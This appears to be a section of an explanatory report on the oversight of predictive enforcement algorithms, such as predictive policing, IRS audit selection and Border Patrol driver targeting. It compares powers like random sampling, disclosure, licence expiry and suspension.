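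Inspectors general and the GAO check agencies from outside their normal chain of command. Inspectors general can demand an agency's records and subpoena documents from its contractors. The GAO has a legal right to agency records and can sue for them. Neither can order an agency to change a model or switch it off. They make recommendations, and Congress can act on them through legislation or the budget.

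The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration has reviewed the models that help the IRS select audits. It lists its three recommendations as open, including one for a plan to measure whether the models work. The IRS can keep using the models in the meantime. Still, without such reviews the public would know very little about the models, so reviewers who can see records are useful even if they cannot give orders.

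### What a city ban reaches

City councils can go further than federal reviewers because they control their own police. The Santa Cruz police chief put a moratorium on predictive policing in 2017, and the city council banned it in 2020. Oakland's council banned it in January 2021. Unlike a moratorium, which a chief can lift without a vote, an ordinance stays in force until the council repeals it.

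A ban's effect depends partly on how it defines predictive policing. If it covers only software sold as forecasting, police can go back to maps of recent crime, which were no fairer on average in the Baltimore simulation. Hand-drawn maps can also create feedback loops. A council that wants to limit these loops would need rules on the records police use and how they allocate patrols, however the map is made.

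A city's ban binds only its own departments. Federal agents and neighbouring forces can still make forecasts and pass them to local officers, and an ordinance about buying software might not stop those officers from acting on the forecasts.

### A call for prohibition in Britain

In the UK, campaigners want a national ban on predictive policing, while the government is expanding police AI. Amnesty International UK's 2025 report *Automated Racism* calls for a ban, a public register of systems and a formal way for people to challenge decisions based on them. The report, which draws on freedom of information requests, interviews and public documents, found that at least 33 police forces, almost three-quarters of the total, had used predictive policing systems. Of these, 32 had used place-based tools and 11 had used tools that assess individuals.

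The count of forces is the report's most useful contribution, because nobody had a complete official list. Its evidence of harm is more mixed. It describes people whom police stopped because their names were on a database they knew nothing about, but some of its statistics cannot show that the tools made policing worse. In Southwark, in south London, where officers used a risk map, police searched Black people 3.3 times as often as white people in the year to March 2021. Amnesty's national figures for the year to March 2023 give a ratio of about 4.2. Southwark's ratio was high, but not unusually so. To find out whether the map made a difference, the report would need to compare Southwark with itself before the map or with similar boroughs that had none.

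As PredPol's results in Los Angeles showed, an error rate means little unless we know the size of the area and the length of the forecast. Amnesty's claim that a West Midlands tool was wrong eight times out of ten therefore calls for caution. Amnesty has a stronger case in Essex, where it found no conclusive evidence that hotspot mapping had any effect on crime. Police should have to show that a tool's benefits justify the extra searches it brings to a neighbourhood.

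The UK government's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, published on 10 June 2026, announced a national centre to develop and spread police AI. The centre will receive £75 million over three years, part of a £140 million programme that also pays for 40 more live facial recognition units. Its first projects concern digital evidence, deepfakes and stolen goods, with no mention of crime forecasts. The government promised independent testing for accuracy and bias, and a public registry of police AI tools with a first version by autumn.

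The promise to test these systems will be harder to keep for crime forecasts than for facial recognition, which the government is using as its model. A laboratory can test facial recognition on thousands of photographs of people whose identities it knows. Independent testers of a crime map would need victim surveys, hospital data or records from deliberately varied patrols, because no laboratory has a list of the unrecorded crimes in places that police rarely visit.

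Jorgensen and colleagues explain that central government departments must publish records of their algorithmic tools but police forces need not. A registry would close that gap. If it listed only each tool's name and purpose, it would fulfil the promise, but residents would learn little. Neither safeguard gives people searched by police in a hotspot a way to challenge the map.

Participants in a workshop run by Jorgensen and colleagues drew a line much like the EU's. They accepted hotspot mapping under strict conditions, but all four groups that assessed predictive profiling of individuals rated it unacceptable. They objected to the premise of predicting who will reoffend, rather than to how well the software did it. The participants came mostly through the network of a police anti-racism programme, so they do not represent the public or the police as a whole. But half of them were police,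 so their rejection is harder to dismiss as the view of campaigners.

### Who can contest a secret forecast?

Enforcement agencies keep their formulas secret so that people cannot avoid being picked. This worry is reasonable, because if the IRS published its scoring formula, a dishonest taxpayer could adjust a return until the score fell. But people who do not know that a score exists cannot show that it is wrong.

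The US Border Patrol's monitoring of drivers shows how far secrecy can go. Tau and Burke reported for the Associated Press in November 2025 that the agency was monitoring millions of drivers across the country (*Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns*). Cameras scan number plates, and software assesses each car's origin and route. According to the Latin Times, agents can ask local police to stop a car that the software flags, and the officers often use a minor reason such as speeding or window tint. Police call these "whisper" or "wall" stops.

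In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* revealed a related practice at the same agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The agency's Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams examine financial records and pass intelligence to local police, who pull over people not suspected of any specific crime. In one case, police stopped a man for an obstructed number plate as he drove across Montana and charged him with driving under the influence.

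Techdirt's *Predictive policing stories* quotes the agent's explanation that databases suggested "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity". The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP is surveilling and detaining drivers with suspicious driving patterns* records that teams in the Spokane and Laredo sectors did such work, which the agency called "intelligence-informed analysis". The published details do not establish that a statistical model picked out the Montana driver, and an agent may have searched the databases himself.

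The man learned the reason only because he was prosecuted and his lawyers were entitled to see the government's evidence. If the officers had found nothing and let him go, he would probably still think they stopped him over his number plate. Courts therefore see few of the mistaken stops, the ones an overseer would most want to examine. They may not see all the prosecutions either. The ACLU of Maine cites former officials who told the Associated Press that Border Patrol had tried to keep its plate readers out of court documents and had proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing details.

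Such stops could also distort the agency's records. If officers report back only when they find drugs or cash, the teams will see the successes but no count of the drivers whose searches found nothing. The published accounts do not say what officers report, so anyone auditing the programme should ask about that first.

Federal rules may not easily cover a traffic stop prompted by a forecast, because the agency could argue that the traffic offence, not the forecast, was the principal basis for the stop. The privacy group EPIC objects in *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data* that the units will not say how they obtained the records, and calls on lawmakers to intervene.

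Publishing the exact transactions that raise a flag would help smugglers, but disclosing the programme's existence, its legal basis, the number of stops and the share of stops that found nothing would help them very little. The same division works in other fields. An inspectorate can publish what its model predicts, which records it uses and how often it visits each type of site, while keeping the weights and the current inspection list confidential.

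Random inspections reduce the risk of disclosing a targeting formula but don't remove it. Suppose a regulator has 10,000 sites and 500 inspections a year, and an operator could save $5,000 by breaking the rules. If the operator knows the formula and keeps its score low, only random inspections can catch it. With a 1% chance of a random visit, which takes 100 of the 500 inspections, the fine would have to exceed $500,000 to outweigh the savings. With a 5% chance, a fine just above $100,000 would be enough, but random visits would take all 500 inspections. Most agencies do not have fines or budgets that large, so they have a reason to keep the formula itself secret.

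### Would an accurate forecast be legitimate?

Some critics think better testing and disclosure are not enough. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan examine systems that use machine learning to predict an individual's future and then base a decision on the prediction. They developed a set of objections and found that all of them applied to each of the eight consequential applications they tested. They argue that redesign does not easily remove these problems, so developers should have to justify using such a system at all.

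Several of their objections match problems enforcement agencies have had. A good prediction does not always lead to a good decision, as Harcourt argued about high-risk groups that respond little to enforcement. What is easy to measure may not be what the agency cares about, as with tax credits and total unpaid tax. The people affected often cannot contest the result.

A more accurate model does not make its forecasts easier for people to contest. Suppose a model correctly estimates that 30% of people with a certain profile will commit a violent offence within two years, and police start visiting all of them at home. Seven in ten of the people visited were never going to commit one, but they cannot prove that now because the forecast concerns the future. A taxpayer in an audit is in a better position, because receipts can show whether an existing return is right.

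Crime maps fall between the two. They contain no prediction about any individual resident, so the objection does not apply directly. But someone stopped on a marked street has no forecast to dispute either, only the officer's account of why they looked suspicious. The objection becomes stronger the more the map influences whom officers stop rather than where they patrol.

Defenders of risk scores reply that someone has to choose which cases to examine, and that people choose badly too, as when IRS staff disagreed about the same returns. A formula treats the same file the same way every time, and an auditor can rerun it on changed inputs, which nobody can do with an inspector's hunch.

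Outsiders can check a predictive system when they have access to its formula or its results. Chicago published its code, but PredPol's forecasts were not available to outsiders until a security lapse. A secret score is harder to examine than a human inspector, whom a lawyer can question in court. Researchers can also audit human discretion through its results, as Elzayn and colleagues did with the IRS's confidential selection rules.

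The argument that a score is more consistent than a person is stronger for some decisions than for others. An environmental inspectorate cannot visit most factories, so it needs some way to choose, and a tested score may be the fairest available. Police, however, do not have to visit people at home because of what they might do. When an agency can decline to make a kind of decision at all, greater consistency is a weak defence of using a score to make it.

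### Six powers compared

Lawmakers who allow such systems can choose among several controls. A useful test of these controls is the earlier example of the 800 metal-plating workshops that inspectors never visited because the model gave them low scores.

| Power | What it would have done about the workshops | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | Nothing, if the evidence was old inspection records | The agency supplies the evidence |
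| Published inspection shares | Shown that none of the 800 had a visit | Cannot show whether visits were needed |
| Mandatory random sample | Shown that about half were in violation | Uses up inspections |
| Outside access to data | Let researchers spot the gap | Cannot reveal results nobody collected |
| Expiry date | Forced a new test | Renewal can become routine |
| Named official who can suspend use | Stopped the scores once the fault was known | May be reluctant to act |

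Under the amended EU text in Osborne Clarke's copy, a judge or an independent authority must authorise each police use of live facial recognition in public places in advance. In an emergency police can start first, but they must apply within 24 hours, and if the authority refuses they must stop and delete the data. Nobody could review a patrol map this way, since it may change every shift. An authority could instead approve what the model predicts, the records used to train it and the largest share of patrols it may direct, and require a new application if any of these changed.

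Publishing inspection shares takes the least extra work of the six, because agencies already log their visits. The regulator would have reported 100 visits for every 100 factories with a recent violation, about six for every 100 other factories, and none for workshops. A resident living beside a workshop could then ask why it was not being inspected. A dishonest workshop owner could also learn that no inspectors were coming, which is a reason to combine publication with random visits.

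Random samples are the most important control, because the others depend on the facts they uncover. A law would need to set a minimum sample size and protect it from budget cuts like those that shrank the IRS's sample. With a legal minimum, the IRS would have had to save money elsewhere or explain to Congress why it could not.

Outside access works best when it is a legal right rather than something the agency chooses to grant. The research on race and tax audits depended on the IRS letting academics work with confidential returns. The EU's rights bodies have a legal power to obtain documents, but it does not cover most maps and audit scores. Access puts privacy at risk, but an agency can limit that risk by letting approved researchers work on its own computers.

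An expiry date on a licence would stop an agency from using a model indefinitely without measuring it. The IRS can now keep using its models while the recommendation to measure them stays open, but under a licence that expired it would lose them unless it produced the measurements. The licence has to last long enough to collect the evidence, which could take four years at 50 random visits a year. A one-year licence would therefore expire before anyone could tell whether the model deserved renewal. A power to suspend the model's use can deal with serious faults before the licence expires.

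The power to check, limit or stop such a system should belong to someone who did not buy it. In the United States, an agency's chief AI officer works inside the agency and can grant waivers as well as enforce the rules. An official outside the agency would be freer to act, provided the law also gave her the random sample results as they came in.

Police forces cannot adopt all of these measures, because officers cannot lawfully search people at random. They can publish the number of patrol hours and searches in each area, with the share of searches that found nothing. They can also vary patrols at random between comparable places and give researchers the logs. These steps would reveal less than a random audit, which is a reason to license police forecasts for shorter periods and set a lower threshold for suspending them.
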